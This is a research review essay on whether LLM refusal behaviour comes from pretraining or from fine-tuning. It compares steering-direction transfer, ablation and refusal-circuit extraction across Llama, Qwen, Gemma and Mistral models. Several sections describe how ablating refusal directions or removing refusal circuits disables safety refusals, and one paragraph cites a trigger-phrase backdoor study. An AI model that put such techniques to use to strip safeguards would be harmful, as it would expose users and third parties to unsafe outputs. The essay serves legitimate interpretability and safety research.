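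Scoring is also difficult because base models often don't stop at the end of the assistant's turn. They may go on to write the user's next message and another reply, so a rule that searches the whole text could count a refusal from the turns the model invented. Yu and colleagues cut each HarmBench reply at the first sign of a new turn and removed any repetition of the prompt from the start. Du and colleagues avoided most of the problem by checking only the start of each reply, but their list of refusal phrases includes "I don't" and "I am not", so a reply that starts with "I don't know" counts as a refusal even though it doesn't object to the request.

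A refusal rate is also little guide to the other replies. Yu and colleagues reported the share of the same HarmBench replies that Llama Guard 3 labelled unsafe. For Llama-3-8B, 55.35 percent of replies counted as refusals and 48.43 percent as unsafe. These add up to more than 100 percent, so at least six of the 159 replies counted as both, perhaps because the model declined and then complied anyway. For the Mistral model, the shares were 35.85 and 42.14 percent, so at least 22 percent of replies were neither refusals nor unsafe.

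The most extreme case comes from *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), which tested a model on 500 harmful prompts in Hausa before fine-tuning it and recorded a 100 percent refusal rate. A judge model rated 96.2 percent of these refusals as low quality, and the paper attributes the result to the model's weak Hausa. The model was also unhelpful on 74.4 percent of harmless prompts.

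Measuring the refusal rate on harmless requests, with the same template and scoring rule, helps to detect such cases. Du and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 1 percent of harmless requests and 21 percent of harmful ones, so it does treat the two sets differently. Yu and colleagues used the harmless half of XSTest, a harder test because its questions sound dangerous. Llama-3-8B refused 0.8 percent of them and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 5.2 percent. Peng and colleagues give no harmless rate alongside their figures for direct requests, so it is impossible to tell how much of Qwen3.5-9B's 97.5 percent is a response to harm and how much is a tendency to decline any request.

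## Directions taken from base models and tried in chat models

Backward transfer shows that a base model can respond to a chat model's direction, but not whether the chat model still relies on anything the base model learned. Researchers test this more directly with forward transfer, in which they extract a direction from the base model and then add it to the chat model's activations or ablate it from them. If fine-tuning only strengthens an existing mechanism (the amplification account), the base model's direction should still control refusal in the chat model. Du and colleagues tried this with three base models and concluded that forward transfer is limited, although their results vary considerably between chat models.

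### Three versions of Llama-3.1-8B

Du and colleagues' main experiment uses the base model Llama-3.1-8B and two chat models built from it. One is Meta's Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, which went through all of Meta's post-training. The other is the supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI trained on its own collection of conversations. Du and colleagues call the Tulu model "intermediate" because its training stopped after supervised fine-tuning, but it isn't an earlier stage of Meta's Instruct model and shares only the base model with it.

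The researchers built each direction by running the model on 128 harmful requests from AdvBench and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. They selected each direction using Arditi and colleagues' method, then tested it on 100 prompts of each kind, ablating it for harmful requests and adding it for harmless ones.

| Model steered | Source of direction | Harmful requests refused, after ablation | Harmless requests refused, after addition |
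|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | no steering | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | Tulu | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | base | 95% | 8% |
| Tulu | no steering | 99% | 1% |
| Tulu | Tulu | 79% | 100% |
| Tulu | base | 99% | 85% |
| Base | no steering | 21% | 1% |
| Base | base | 17% | 59% |

The Instruct model's own direction controls its refusals almost completely, while the base model's direction barely affects them. Ablating the base direction removed three of 98 refusals, and adding it produced eight where there had been none. The Tulu direction worked far better, even though neither chat model descends from the other. Separate post-training therefore seems to have given the two chat models something in common that the base direction mostly lacks. Both sets of training data may have taught the same standard style of refusal.

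Ablating the direction taken from the base model had little effect even in the base model. The ablation's failure in the Instruct model would be stronger evidence that the mechanism had changed if the direction had controlled refusal in the base model.

### What low similarity does to each intervention

Du and colleagues found very low cosine similarity between the base direction and the directions from both chat models. A short calculation shows why this affects ablation more than addition. Let $\hat u$ be the chat model's refusal direction and $\hat b$ the base model's, both scaled to length one, and let $c = \hat u \cdot \hat b$ be their cosine similarity. At the layer and token position that the chat direction came from, the chat model's harmful and harmless means differ by $a\hat u$, where $a$ is the distance between them. Ablating the base direction changes this difference to

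$$a\hat u - (\hat b \cdot a\hat u)\,\hat b = a(\hat u - c\,\hat b)$$

Suppose the harmful and harmless means differ by a vector of length $a$ along the chat direction, and the base direction has cosine $c$ with the chat direction. Ablating the base direction leaves a gap of $a(1 - c^2)$ along the chat direction. Adding a base vector of length $\ell$ moves the activations by $c\ell$ along the chat direction. With a cosine of 0.2, ablation leaves 96 percent of the gap, while adding a vector of length $a$ moves harmless prompts a fifth of the way to the harmful mean. With a cosine of 0.9, ablation leaves 19 percent of the gap and addition covers 90 percent of it. A modest overlap can therefore have a visible effect under addition and almost none under ablation. The calculation ignores what later layers do with the rest of the base vector.

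The effect of adding a vector also depends on its length. Du and colleagues added each vector at its natural length, without the tunable coefficient that Kissane and colleagues used, and they don't report the lengths. A short base vector would have less effect on the Instruct model whatever its direction. But the base vector was long enough to affect at least one chat model, since adding it made the Tulu model refuse 85 percent of harmless requests.

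The low cosine similarity may also depend partly on where the researchers read the activations. All three directions came from layer 11, but the Instruct direction came from the last token of the prompt and the base direction from the fourth-last. In the plain template they used for the base model, the fourth-last token is probably the final word of the request. In the chat models Zhao and colleagues studied, activations at the end of the request mainly reflected harmfulness, while those at the end of the template reflected refusal.

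Nguyen and colleagues provide better controlled evidence that fine-tuning itself moves the refusal direction. They trained several chat models from each base model and compared the directions at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, every training method moved the direction away from the base model's. The resulting directions also differed from one another, but those from supervised fine-tuning and the preference method ORPO were more similar to each other than to those from a third method, which trained the model to write out its reasoning before each safety decision. In Gemma's late layers, the directions from the first two methods still had a cosine similarity of 0.72.

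Sampling noise is unlikely to explain these shifts. When Nguyen and colleagues recomputed the directions on resampled prompts, the cosine similarities stayed above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the fine-tuned Qwen models, where they were 0.7 to 0.8. They did not test whether the base directions could steer the fine-tuned models.

### The Tulu exception

The Tulu results fit poorly with a general failure of forward transfer. Adding the base direction made the Tulu model refuse 85 percent of harmless requests, compared with 59 percent for the base model. Du and colleagues don't discuss this figure in their main text, where they say the base direction generally can't steer either chat model. In an appendix, they call it an abnormal case. They suggest that the Tulu model may be more prone to refusing, and that direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better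 and worse replies, may have reduced this tendency in the Instruct model.

The explanation is possible but hard to assess. Without steering, the Tulu model refused only 1 percent of harmless requests, so any such tendency appears only when something pushes the model towards refusal. The Instruct model also had different training data, which could explain the difference as easily as preference optimization. A control that adds random vectors of the same length would help, but Du and colleagues report none. If random vectors also made the Tulu model refuse, the 85 percent would be weak evidence about the base direction. If they didn't, the Tulu model must be able to turn something in the base direction into a refusal.

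Ablating the base direction left the Tulu model's refusal rate at 99 percent, but this doesn't rule out that the direction overlaps with the model's refusal mechanism. Even ablating the Tulu model's own direction only lowered the rate to 79 percent. That direction can't be a poor one in general, since ablating it in the Instruct model cut refusals from 98 to 36 percent. The Tulu model probably has other ways of producing refusals that don't depend on this direction.

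### The truthfulness direction

Du and colleagues also looked for a direction that represents whether the model treats a statement as true, and post-training changed this one very little. They used simple statements, such as ones about which country a city is in, and subtracted the mean activation on false statements from the mean on true ones. They then gave the model four labelled examples and a new statement, and checked whether adding or subtracting the direction switched its answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE".

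Each intervention's score is how far it moved the difference between the probabilities of the two answers, as a share of the largest possible movement. For example, if the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" averages −0.8 on false statements and the intervention raises it to 0.64, the difference has moved 1.44 out of a possible 1.8, for a score of 0.8. On six sets of statements, the Instruct model's own direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88, and the base model's scored between 0.66 and 0.90. The two scores never differed by more than 0.04 on the same set. For the Tulu model, the largest difference was 0.02, and a base and Instruct pair from the Mistral family gave similar results.

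The base direction could also be used to classify the Instruct model's activations as true or false. The resulting classifier's accuracy was within 3.8 percentage points of that of a classifier built from the Instruct model's own direction. Du and colleagues say that these classifiers transfer from base models to chat models and from chat models to base models, but they report truthfulness results only for transfer from base to chat.

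This comparison makes it unlikely that the refusal results arose because post-training rearranged the activations so thoroughly that no direction from the base model still works. But the two experiments differ in ways that favour transfer of the truthfulness direction. The researchers gave every model the same text in the truthfulness experiment, whereas each model had its own template in the refusal experiment. They also steered truthfulness at several layers and needed to change only a one-word answer.

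In a third experiment, Du and colleagues copied activations from one model into another to see whether they would restore a correct judgement about a fact. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the chat model, but those from the chat model often failed in the base model. Refusal shows roughly the reverse pattern, since Kissane and colleagues had already found that refusal directions from chat models worked in two base models.

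### Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2

Those two base models were Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. Du and colleagues also tested forward transfer in the chat versions of both. These pairs give a fairer comparison than Llama-3.1-8B does. In each pair, the base and chat directions came from the same layer and the last token of the prompt. Kissane and colleagues had also found that each base model's direction controlled refusal in that model.

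| Intervention | Source of direction | Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | Gemma 2 9B IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, harmful requests refused | no steering | 85% | 98% |
| Ablation, harmful requests refused | chat model | 4% | 0% |
| Ablation, harmful requests refused | base model | 13% | 87% |
| Addition, harmless requests refused | no steering | 3% | 2% |
| Addition, harmless requests refused | chat model | 68% | 75% |
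| Addition, harmless requests refused | base model | 27% | 9% |

In Qwen, ablating the base direction cut refusals of harmful requests by 72 percentage points, almost 90 percent of the 81-point cut from ablating the chat direction. Adding the base direction had a little over a third of the chat direction's effect. In Gemma, the base direction had only about a tenth of the chat direction's effect under either intervention. Du and colleagues conclude that neither base direction can successfully steer the chat model, which is a fair description of Gemma but wrong about ablation in Qwen.

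Qwen therefore fits the amplification account well, because ablating a direction taken from the base model removes most of the chat model's refusals. It is also by far the smallest model in these experiments. Gemma is the clearest case of one-way transfer, because the base and chat directions both worked in the base model, but the base direction had little effect on the chat model. These two results come from different studies, and Kissane and colleagues built their vectors from fewer prompts. Even so, fine-tuning in Gemma can't merely have increased the chat model's reliance on the direction found in the base model.

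### Earlier tests on Llama models

*Base LLMs refuse too* also includes one test of a base model's direction in a chat model. In Vicuna 7B, which was made from LLaMA 1 7B, ablating the base model's direction did not suppress refusals, although ablating the chat model's own direction did. This agrees with the results for Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B Instruct. As with Llama-3.1-8B, ablation had also done little in the base model, so the base direction may have represented refusal poorly even there.

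An older experiment, reported in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), appears to contradict these failures. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat with vectors from its base model. They tested seven behaviours, including refusal, and concluded that the effect transferred significantly, especially between layers 10 and 15.

Their refusal vector measures something different, however. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate questions that a model isn't supposed to answer directly, each with two possible replies labelled A and B. One question asks how to plagiarise an essay without detection. One reply suggests rewording sentences, and the other declines to help. The researchers ran the model on each question twice, once with the letter of the refusing reply at the end and once with the letter of the complying reply. They subtracted the activations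 at the letter and averaged over 408 questions:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_r,\,c_c)\in D} \big[h(p, c_r) - h(p, c_c)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the question with its two replies, $c_r$ is the letter of the refusing reply and $c_c$ is the letter of the complying one. Both runs contain the same request, so its harmfulness largely cancels out, leaving the difference between choosing a refusal and choosing an answer, both already written in the prompt. Du and colleagues used a direction that contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, taken from prompts without replies. A base model could represent the choice between two written replies without any tendency to refuse the request itself.

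Panickssery and colleagues also used a different test. They measured the probability that the chat model gave to the refusing answer's letter on 50 new multiple-choice questions in the same format. With the chat model's own vector at layer 13, this probability averaged 0.42 after subtraction, 0.74 without steering and 0.89 after addition. At that strength, the vector had almost no effect on free-text answers. GPT-4 rated how strongly those answers refused on a scale from 0 to 10, and the averages were 4.60, 4.62 and 4.62, in the same order. Larger multiples of the vector did change free-text answers, but the researchers report base-to-chat transfer only for the multiple-choice questions.

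The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the disagreement. In Llama 2, the similarity between base and chat vectors fell with depth except for a peak between layers 7 and 15. Du and colleagues took their directions from layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same number of layers. Differences in how the researchers built and tested the vectors are a more likely cause, although Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 were also trained differently. The Llama 2 result is good evidence that a base model and its chat model represent a written refusal in similar ways, but much weaker evidence that they share whatever makes the chat model refuse a harmful request on its own.

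## What a shared direction can show about origin

Kissane and colleagues concluded from their steering experiments that the refusal representation in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 is "already learned and used before fine-tuning". Without the behavioural evidence that they also had, the argument for an origin in pretraining runs like this:

1. Adding or ablating the chat model's direction changes how often the base model refuses.
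2. So the base model uses this direction to select which requests to refuse, even when nobody steers it.
3. So the mechanism was in place before fine-tuning, which only strengthened it.
4. So the model learned to refuse from ordinary human text.

The first claim is an experimental result that holds for some models. Each later claim goes beyond what the intervention measures and could be false even if the claim before it is true.

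### A two-coordinate example

A made-up example shows how a direction can work in a base model that doesn't use it. Suppose a model's state just before it replies consists of two numbers. The harm coordinate is how strongly the model recognises harm in the request. The refusal coordinate is the log-odds of opening with a refusal, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of refusing and the probability of not refusing. Log-odds of −3, 0 and 3 correspond to refusal probabilities of about 5, 50 and 95 percent. Arditi and colleagues used the same scale for their quick estimates of refusal.

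| Model | Harmful request | Harmless request | Direction (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (4, −3) | (0, −3) | (4, 0) |
| Chat | (4, 3) | (0, −3) | (4, 6) |

The base model recognises harm as strongly as the chat model does, but it refuses 5 percent of harmful requests and 5 percent of harmless ones. This is the purest form of the connection account, because fine-tuning has changed only the refusal coordinate for harmful requests.

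Adding the chat direction to the base model's harmless state gives (0, −3) + (4, 6) = (4, 3), so the base model now refuses about 95 percent of the time. Adding the base direction to the chat model's harmless state gives (0, −3) + (4, 0) = (4, −3), and refusal stays at about 5 percent. Backward transfer succeeds and forward transfer fails. The cosine similarity between the directions is

$$\frac{4 \times 4 + 0 \times 6}{4 \times \sqrt{52}} \approx 0.55$$

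The chat model's refusal direction works in the base model because the two models share the part of refusal that produces the text. Like any model trained on enough polite rejections, the base model can write a refusal once something raises the log-odds of refusing. It has no step that raises them specifically for harmful requests, so the added vector has to raise them instead.

The comparison in Appendix J would also give a positive result, because harm alone separates the base model's two states along the chat direction. The failure of forward transfer does not show that the chat model inherited nothing, since its harm coordinate comes unchanged from the base model.

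The example resembles the results for Gemma 2 9B, where the chat direction induced refusals in the base model but adding the base direction did little in the chat model. Several other results don't fit:

- The base models that Kissane and colleagues tested refused about half of the harmful requests and very few harmless ones.
- In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the base model's own direction made it refuse many harmless requests, as Du and colleagues found, and the same direction worked even better in the Tulu model. In the example, it would have no effect in either model.
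- Ablating the base direction in Qwen 1.5's chat model removed most of its refusals of harmful requests. In the example, removing the harm coordinate from the final state (4, 3) leaves (0, 3), and the model still refuses 95 percent of the time.

The example fails here partly because it treats the two coordinates as independent. In a real network, later layers could compute the refusal coordinate from the harm coordinate. The simplest version of such a link is

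$$z = -3 + k\,m$$

where $m$ is recognised harm, $z$ is the log-odds of refusing and $k$ is the strength of the link. The base model in the example has $k = 0$, and the chat model has $k = 1.5$, because −3 + 1.5 × 4 = 3. If an experimenter adds harm to the chat model's state before the link acts, the model refuses. If the experimenter adds it afterwards, nothing happens.

Zhao and colleagues found some evidence for such a sequence in Llama-3 8B Instruct. Adding the harmfulness direction produced the most refusals at layer 9, while the refusal direction worked best at layer 11. The harmfulness direction was much weaker in Llama-2 and Qwen2. The link between harmfulness and refusal may be less direct in those models, or the researchers' vector may have captured less of what the link uses.

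### What addition tests

The example is a version of a known problem in interpretability. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) studies activation patching, in which researchers replace part of a network's activation on one input with the same part from another input. It describes a small network in which patching changes the output as expected, but through a unit that is normally inactive.

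A network with three hidden units produces this effect with the following weights. The first unit copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second is always zero and has an output weight of 2. The third copies the input and has an output weight of 1. For an input of 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1.

A researcher then patches the direction halfway between the first two units, using its value for an input of 5. This adds 2 to each of those units, so the hidden layer becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Because this is the correct output for an input of 5, the patched direction appears to carry the input to the output, even though the network never uses the second unit without an intervention.

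The base model in the two-coordinate example has the same structure. Its harm coordinate varies between requests but doesn't affect refusal, while its refusal coordinate affects refusal but doesn't vary. One of the paper's checks compares how widely the examples spread along the part of a direction that affects the output and along the part that doesn't. In this base model, the spread along the refusal coordinate would be zero.

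*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares this kind of intervention with replacing the whole activation at the same place. It cites an earlier experiment in which patching one misleading direction reduced a model's preference for the correct answer by 46.7 percent, while patching the whole component gave −8 percent. A researcher could run the same comparison on a base model by replacing its entire state on a harmless request with its state on a harmful one. In the two-coordinate base model, this changes (0, −3) to (4, −3) and produces no extra refusals, which exposes the missing step. Neither Kissane's group nor Du's reports this test for refusal.

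*Whose Effect Is It?* also mentions a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that effects produced through dormant pathways can still be meaningful. For refusal, that seems partly right. If adding the direction makes the base model refuse, the model contains a mechanism for turning some internal state into a refusal, and that mechanism must have formed during pretraining or mid-training. But the amplification account holds only if the base model also reaches that state by itself when a request is harmful.

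Evidence from chat models suggests that adding a refusal vector can bypass the step that selects harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues identified the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B Chat, and found that these heads normally attend to the instruction. Cheng and colleagues steered three other chat models while freezing every attention score at its unsteered value, so the added vector couldn't change which tokens the model drew information from. Steering lost only 8.83 percent of its performance. An added refusal vector therefore needs little further attention to the request, although an ordinary refusal depends on that attention.

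This also limits what the overlap between Cheng and colleagues' circuits can show about origin. They applied all the vectors in a given model at the same layer and included only connections from that layer onwards, so the circuits describe how a model turns a steered state into a refusal. The overlap was a real finding, since random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10 percent of the steering effect. But two models could share this later part of the process and still differ in how they determine what to refuse.

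### What ablation tests

Ablation is stronger evidence because it removes only what is already in the activations. It also can't produce a false positive in a model that never refuses, since there are no refusals to remove. In the two-coordinate base model, ablating the chat direction changes the refusal rate on harmful requests from about 5 to about 6 percent.

Ablating a refusal direction and adding it often give different results. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) extracted refusal directions from chat models in several families and tested both interventions. Both worked in Llama, where ablation reduced refusals of harmful text prompts and addition produced refusals of harmless ones. Only ablation worked in Mistral, and only addition worked in Qwen. Neither worked in Gemma, and ablation increased refusals in both Gemma and Qwen. Testing only addition would therefore have led to the opposite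 conclusion about Mistral and Qwen from testing only ablation.

Ablation can increase refusals because it sets the component along the direction to zero, which is not necessarily the normal value for a harmless request. In the two-coordinate chat model, ablating the chat direction moves both harmful and harmless requests to about (1.4, −0.9), where the model refuses 28 percent of the time, down from 95 percent for harmful requests and up from 5 percent for harmless ones. This may or may not be what happened in Qwen and Gemma, but it is a reason to measure the effect of ablation on harmless requests too.

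A more serious difficulty for questions of origin is that ablation may remove recognition of harm, which every route to refusal needs. Suppose that a base model has a link of strength 0.75. Its log-odds on a harmful request are −3 + 0.75 × 4 = 0, so it refuses half of the time. Fine-tuning could reach the chat model's 95 percent in two ways. It could double the strength of the existing link, or it could leave that link alone and build a separate one of the same strength:

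$$z = -3 + (k_{\text{old}} + k_{\text{new}})\,m$$

Setting $k_{\text{old}} = 1.5$ and $k_{\text{new}} = 0$ gives the amplification account. If both are 0.75, half of the chat model's mechanism is new. The log-odds on a harmful request are 3 in both cases, and they fall to −3 if a researcher ablates the harm coordinate before the links act, so the experiment can't distinguish the two accounts.

A base model with no link between harm and refusal could still supply a direction that works in this test. Its difference in means would be the harm coordinate, and ablating that coordinate in the chat model would stop a refusal mechanism that fine-tuning alone had built. In Qwen 1.5, ablating the base direction removed most of the chat model's refusals. This shows that the refusals depend on something the base model also represents, but that could be harm rather than refusal, so the result is weaker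 support for amplification than it first appears.

There is some evidence that ablation acts before the output stage. Arditi and colleagues asked an ablated Llama-3 8B Instruct to repeat a stock refusal sentence, and it did. So ablation had not simply blocked the words, but this test doesn't show whether it had removed the model's recognition of harm or the link between that recognition and refusal.

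Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion task could help separate these possibilities. A researcher would ablate the direction and then ask the model whether the request could cause harm. If the model still answered correctly, ablation must have removed something other than recognition. Qwen2 could still judge harm after the refusal direction was subtracted. This makes it less likely that ablating such a direction merely hides the harm, at least when the direction comes from the last template token. Nobody appears to have run this test on a base model, whose answers might be too unreliable to use.

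### Refusal without steering

The best reply on behalf of the amplification account is that Kissane and colleagues' base models refused mainly harmful requests even without steering. A dormant pathway can't explain this, because there was no intervention to activate one. Something in these models already made refusal more likely when a request was harmful, so in the terms of the example, $k$ was above zero before post-training.

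This rules out the two-coordinate base model as a description of the tested models, but it doesn't show that the chat models refuse by the same mechanism as the base models. A base model might predict a refusal because an assistant in a dialogue would probably give one. Fine-tuning might then add a more direct route from harm to refusal that dominates in the chat model. The refusal rates would look the same as if fine-tuning had strengthened the original route.

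The case for amplification is therefore strongest when the base model refuses selectively, ablating the chat direction stops those refusals, and ablating the base direction stops the chat model's refusals. Qwen 1.5 0.5B meets all three conditions. Gemma 2 9B fails the third, and Llama-3.1-8B is known to meet only the first.

The asymmetry in Gemma is some evidence that fine-tuning changed the mechanism, but transfer can be asymmetric for other reasons. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 213 sets of closely matched prompts to compare refusals of unanswerable questions (knowledge refusals) with refusals of unsafe ones (safety refusals) inside the same models. At the layer where the two refusal directions were most similar, their cosine similarities ranged from 0.70 to 0.79. Yet classifiers trained on safety refusals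 identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, while those trained on knowledge refusals were only 58 to 63 percent accurate on safety refusals.

Both directions in each comparison came from the same finished model, so a difference in training stage can't explain that asymmetry. Son and colleagues suggest that the safety direction contains more of what the two kinds of refusal share, while the knowledge direction contains more that is specific to knowledge refusals. A chat model's direction could be more widely useful than its base model's for a similar reason. But Son and colleagues tested transfer with classifiers rather than steering, so the parallel is only suggestive.

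### The controls that steering studies need

Some of this uncertainty comes from missing controls. The most obvious control is to repeat each intervention with random directions, scaling any added vector to the length of the refusal vector. This would test whether any disturbance produces refusals, a question that also arises for the Tulu model. Neither Kissane and colleagues nor Du and colleagues report this control, although it takes little compute.

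*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) did run this control, in a study of models that decline questions about an image when the image doesn't contain the answer. It compared a direction derived from the models' behaviour with random directions and with directions computed after shuffling the prompt labels. The paper claims the refusal direction was specific only under the two prompt conditions where the controls ran, and only relative to directions generated from a single random seed. Drawing many random directions would show how unusual the refusal direction's effect is.

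A random direction is a weak control for ablation. It is almost perpendicular to everything the model represents, so removing it should do very little. A direction that separates two harmless topics would be a stronger control, because ablating it removes something the model represents. If ablating it also reduced refusals, the effect of ablating the refusal direction would be much less informative.

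Another control would be to test a refusal direction from an unrelated model. There is no reason to expect two separately pretrained models to use the same coordinates for the same concept, so a direction from one should work no better than chance in the other, even if their activations have the same number of dimensions. If so, transfer between related models would have to depend on their shared weights rather than on some general property of refusal vectors. None of the base-model steering studies report such a test. Du and colleagues came closest when they tried the Tulu direction in Meta's Instruct model, but both models started from Llama-3.1-8B.

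Researchers also need to take the directions from matching layers and token positions, because harm and refusal show up most clearly at different ones. Du and colleagues matched both in Qwen and Gemma but only the layer in Llama, so the failure to transfer is more informative in Gemma than in Llama.

Coherence checks test whether an intervention has damaged the model more generally. Arditi and colleagues found that ablation did little damage on most benchmarks, but it lowered Qwen 7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 6.3 percentage points. Kissane and colleagues judged coherence by reading their base models' replies, and Du and colleagues report no coherence measure for their refusal experiments.

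A model can write good prose and still fail such a check. When *Behavior Beyond Text* increased the strength of the added refusal vector in models that could use software tools, the models became less likely to act at all, and both unsafe and ordinary tool calls fell towards zero. Keeping the intervention within the normal size of the model's activations doesn't help much either, because *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that an edit of ordinary size can still activate a dormant pathway.

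### When refusal appeared and what text it came from

Even with every control in place, steering could show only that a mechanism existed before post-training, not that the model learned it from ordinary human text. A released base model may already have been trained on assistant transcripts or instruction data during pretraining or mid-training, as commenters on Kissane and colleagues' post pointed out.

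Steering experiments act on a model's finished weights, which carry no record of the documents that shaped them. If two base models had identical weights but only one had been trained on chatbot refusals, every steering experiment would give the same result in both, although in practice such different data would not produce identical weights. The amplification account could therefore be right about the mechanism while the data account is right about its source.

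Deciding between possible sources of refusal requires evidence about the training data. A researcher could train two models on corpora that differ only in their assistant-style text and compare how often they refuse. Another option is to follow one model through pretraining and check whether selective refusal appears before the model is trained on any such text. With existing models, the closest substitute is to test a base model whose training data predates the spread of chatbot transcripts.

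## Refusal circuits extracted from base models

Yu and colleagues searched for the parts of a base model that produce its refusals, which steering experiments don't identify. They report finding a refusal circuit, a small subset of the network's components that can refuse on its own, in every model they tested. This is the most direct claim that a refusal mechanism exists before fine-tuning. However, their search is itself a form of training, so it could have either found circuits already in the model or assembled them.

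### Learning which neurons to keep

Each MLP in these models has three weight matrices, called gate, up and down. The gate and up matrices map the residual stream into a larger hidden layer, where the model multiplies their outputs together, and the down matrix maps the result back. Yu and colleagues count each output of each matrix as a neuron and give it a score. Neurons with a score above zero belong to the circuit $C$, and the rest belong to its complement $\bar C$. These yes-or-no choices form a mask. The search changes only the scores, not the model's weights.

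The training data were 100 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a compliant answer. The search runs the network with only the circuit's neurons active and again with only the complement's, and adjusts the scores to reduce

$$L = L_{\text{refuse}}(C) + L_{\text{comply}}(\bar C) + \lambda\,S$$

The first term is the circuit's prediction error on the refusals, and the second is the complement's prediction error on the compliant answers. Without the second term, the search could get a low refusal error by keeping most of the network. $S$ penalises large circuits, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.05. A yes-or-no choice has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so the search uses the slope of a smooth curve when it updates the scores.

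The search stopped after 50 updates. Yu and colleagues then ranked the neurons by score and kept only those above a cut-off between 0.47 and 0.50. Any neuron that scored between zero and the cut-off was in the circuit during training but not in the version they tested.

### The circuits alone and the models without them

The final circuits had densities of 0.74 percent in Llama-3-8B, 0.80 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.75 percent in the Mistral model. The search covered only MLP neurons, so an isolated circuit still has all the model's attention layers and embeddings.

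The three isolated circuits refused all the harmful requests from BeaverTails, which the search had not used, and their complements refused none. The test had only 50 prompts, so a circuit with a true refusal rate of 94 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of refusing every one.

The researchers also removed each circuit from the whole model by setting its neurons' outputs to zero. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons from each weight matrix. They tested both altered versions on the 159 HarmBench requests used for the intact models and scored the responses the same way.

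| Model | Measure | Intact | Circuit removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | refusals | 55.35% | 0.00% | 37.74% |
| Llama-3-8B | unsafe replies | 48.43% | 91.19% | 49.06% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | refusals | 61.01% | 0.63% | 22.64% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | unsafe replies | 32.70% | 88.68% | 64.15% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | refusals | 35.85% | 0.63% | 42.14% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | unsafe replies | 42.14% | 88.05% | 35.22% |

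Yu and colleagues conclude that weak refusal circuits already exist in pretrained models and cause their refusals. Only the Llama and Qwen results are relevant to that claim, because the Mistral model was the Instruct version.

The circuit's effect is much easier to distinguish from the effect of random removal in Llama than in Qwen. Random removal left Llama's rate of unsafe replies almost unchanged, although it cut refusals by about a third. In Qwen, removing the circuit reduced refusals by 60 points, and random removal reduced them by 38. Random removal also caused more than half as large a rise in Qwen's unsafe replies as removing the circuit did. Much of Qwen's refusal is therefore lost when almost any neurons are removed. Yu and colleagues used only one random set per model, so the table doesn't show how much this effect varies between random sets.

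### Finding a mechanism or building one

A mask can only delete parts of a network, but the choice of what to delete can give the network abilities it didn't have. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, learned masks over the frozen weights of BERT and two related models for eleven language tasks. The masked models performed about as well as fine-tuned ones. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports masks over random, untrained weights that match the performance of a trained network, though the random network can't reasonably be said to have already contained a mechanism for the task.

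The same thing could happen with refusal. For example, suppose three units in a base model each add a fixed amount to the log-odds of refusing.

| Unit | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Apology wording | +3 | +3 |
| Answering the question | −6 | −6 |
| Recognised harm | +3 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | −3 |

The intact model refuses 50 percent of harmful requests and 5 percent of harmless ones, much like the real base models. If a search keeps only the apology unit, the isolated circuit refuses 95 percent of harmful requests. Removing that unit from the intact model lowers the log-odds of refusing a harmful request to −3, so the model refuses only 5 percent of them. The apology unit responds identically to every request, and the unit that makes the model's refusals selective is in the complement, the part of the model the search left out. The two results would still look like the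 discovery of a refusal circuit.

The harm unit would pass the same two tests with the same scores. The units behave differently only on harmless requests, where the apology unit alone produces a refusal 95 percent of the time and the harm unit alone does so 50 percent of the time.

Yu and colleagues tested whole models on harmless questions from XSTest, but they report no test of the isolated circuits on harmless requests. The search also doesn't favor circuits that refuse only harmful requests. Every refusal in its training data answers a harmful request, so a circuit that refuses everything fits those refusals perfectly. A circuit could therefore get the 100 percent score without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

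Some of the same researchers had already run this kind of test in *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026). They trained chat models to refuse whenever a prompt contained a secret trigger phrase, then used a similar search to isolate the neurons responsible. The isolated circuit refused every prompt with the trigger and almost none without it. The search had penalised the circuit for reproducing the model's normal behaviour on prompts without the trigger. But when they extracted circuits for ordinary safety refusals, they reported results only for harmful requests.

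One control for the search would be to run it on a model with randomised weights, where there is no learned circuit to find. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) did this in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* for three grammatical and labelling tasks in BERT, training a mask and a small output layer together. On working out which words in a sentence depend on which, the search scored 86.9 percent on the pretrained model, 54.3 percent after they randomised everything except the word embeddings, and 39.8 percent after they randomised those too. On part-of-speech tagging, which depends mostly on the identity of each word, the scores were 93.4, 87.5 and 71.5 percent.

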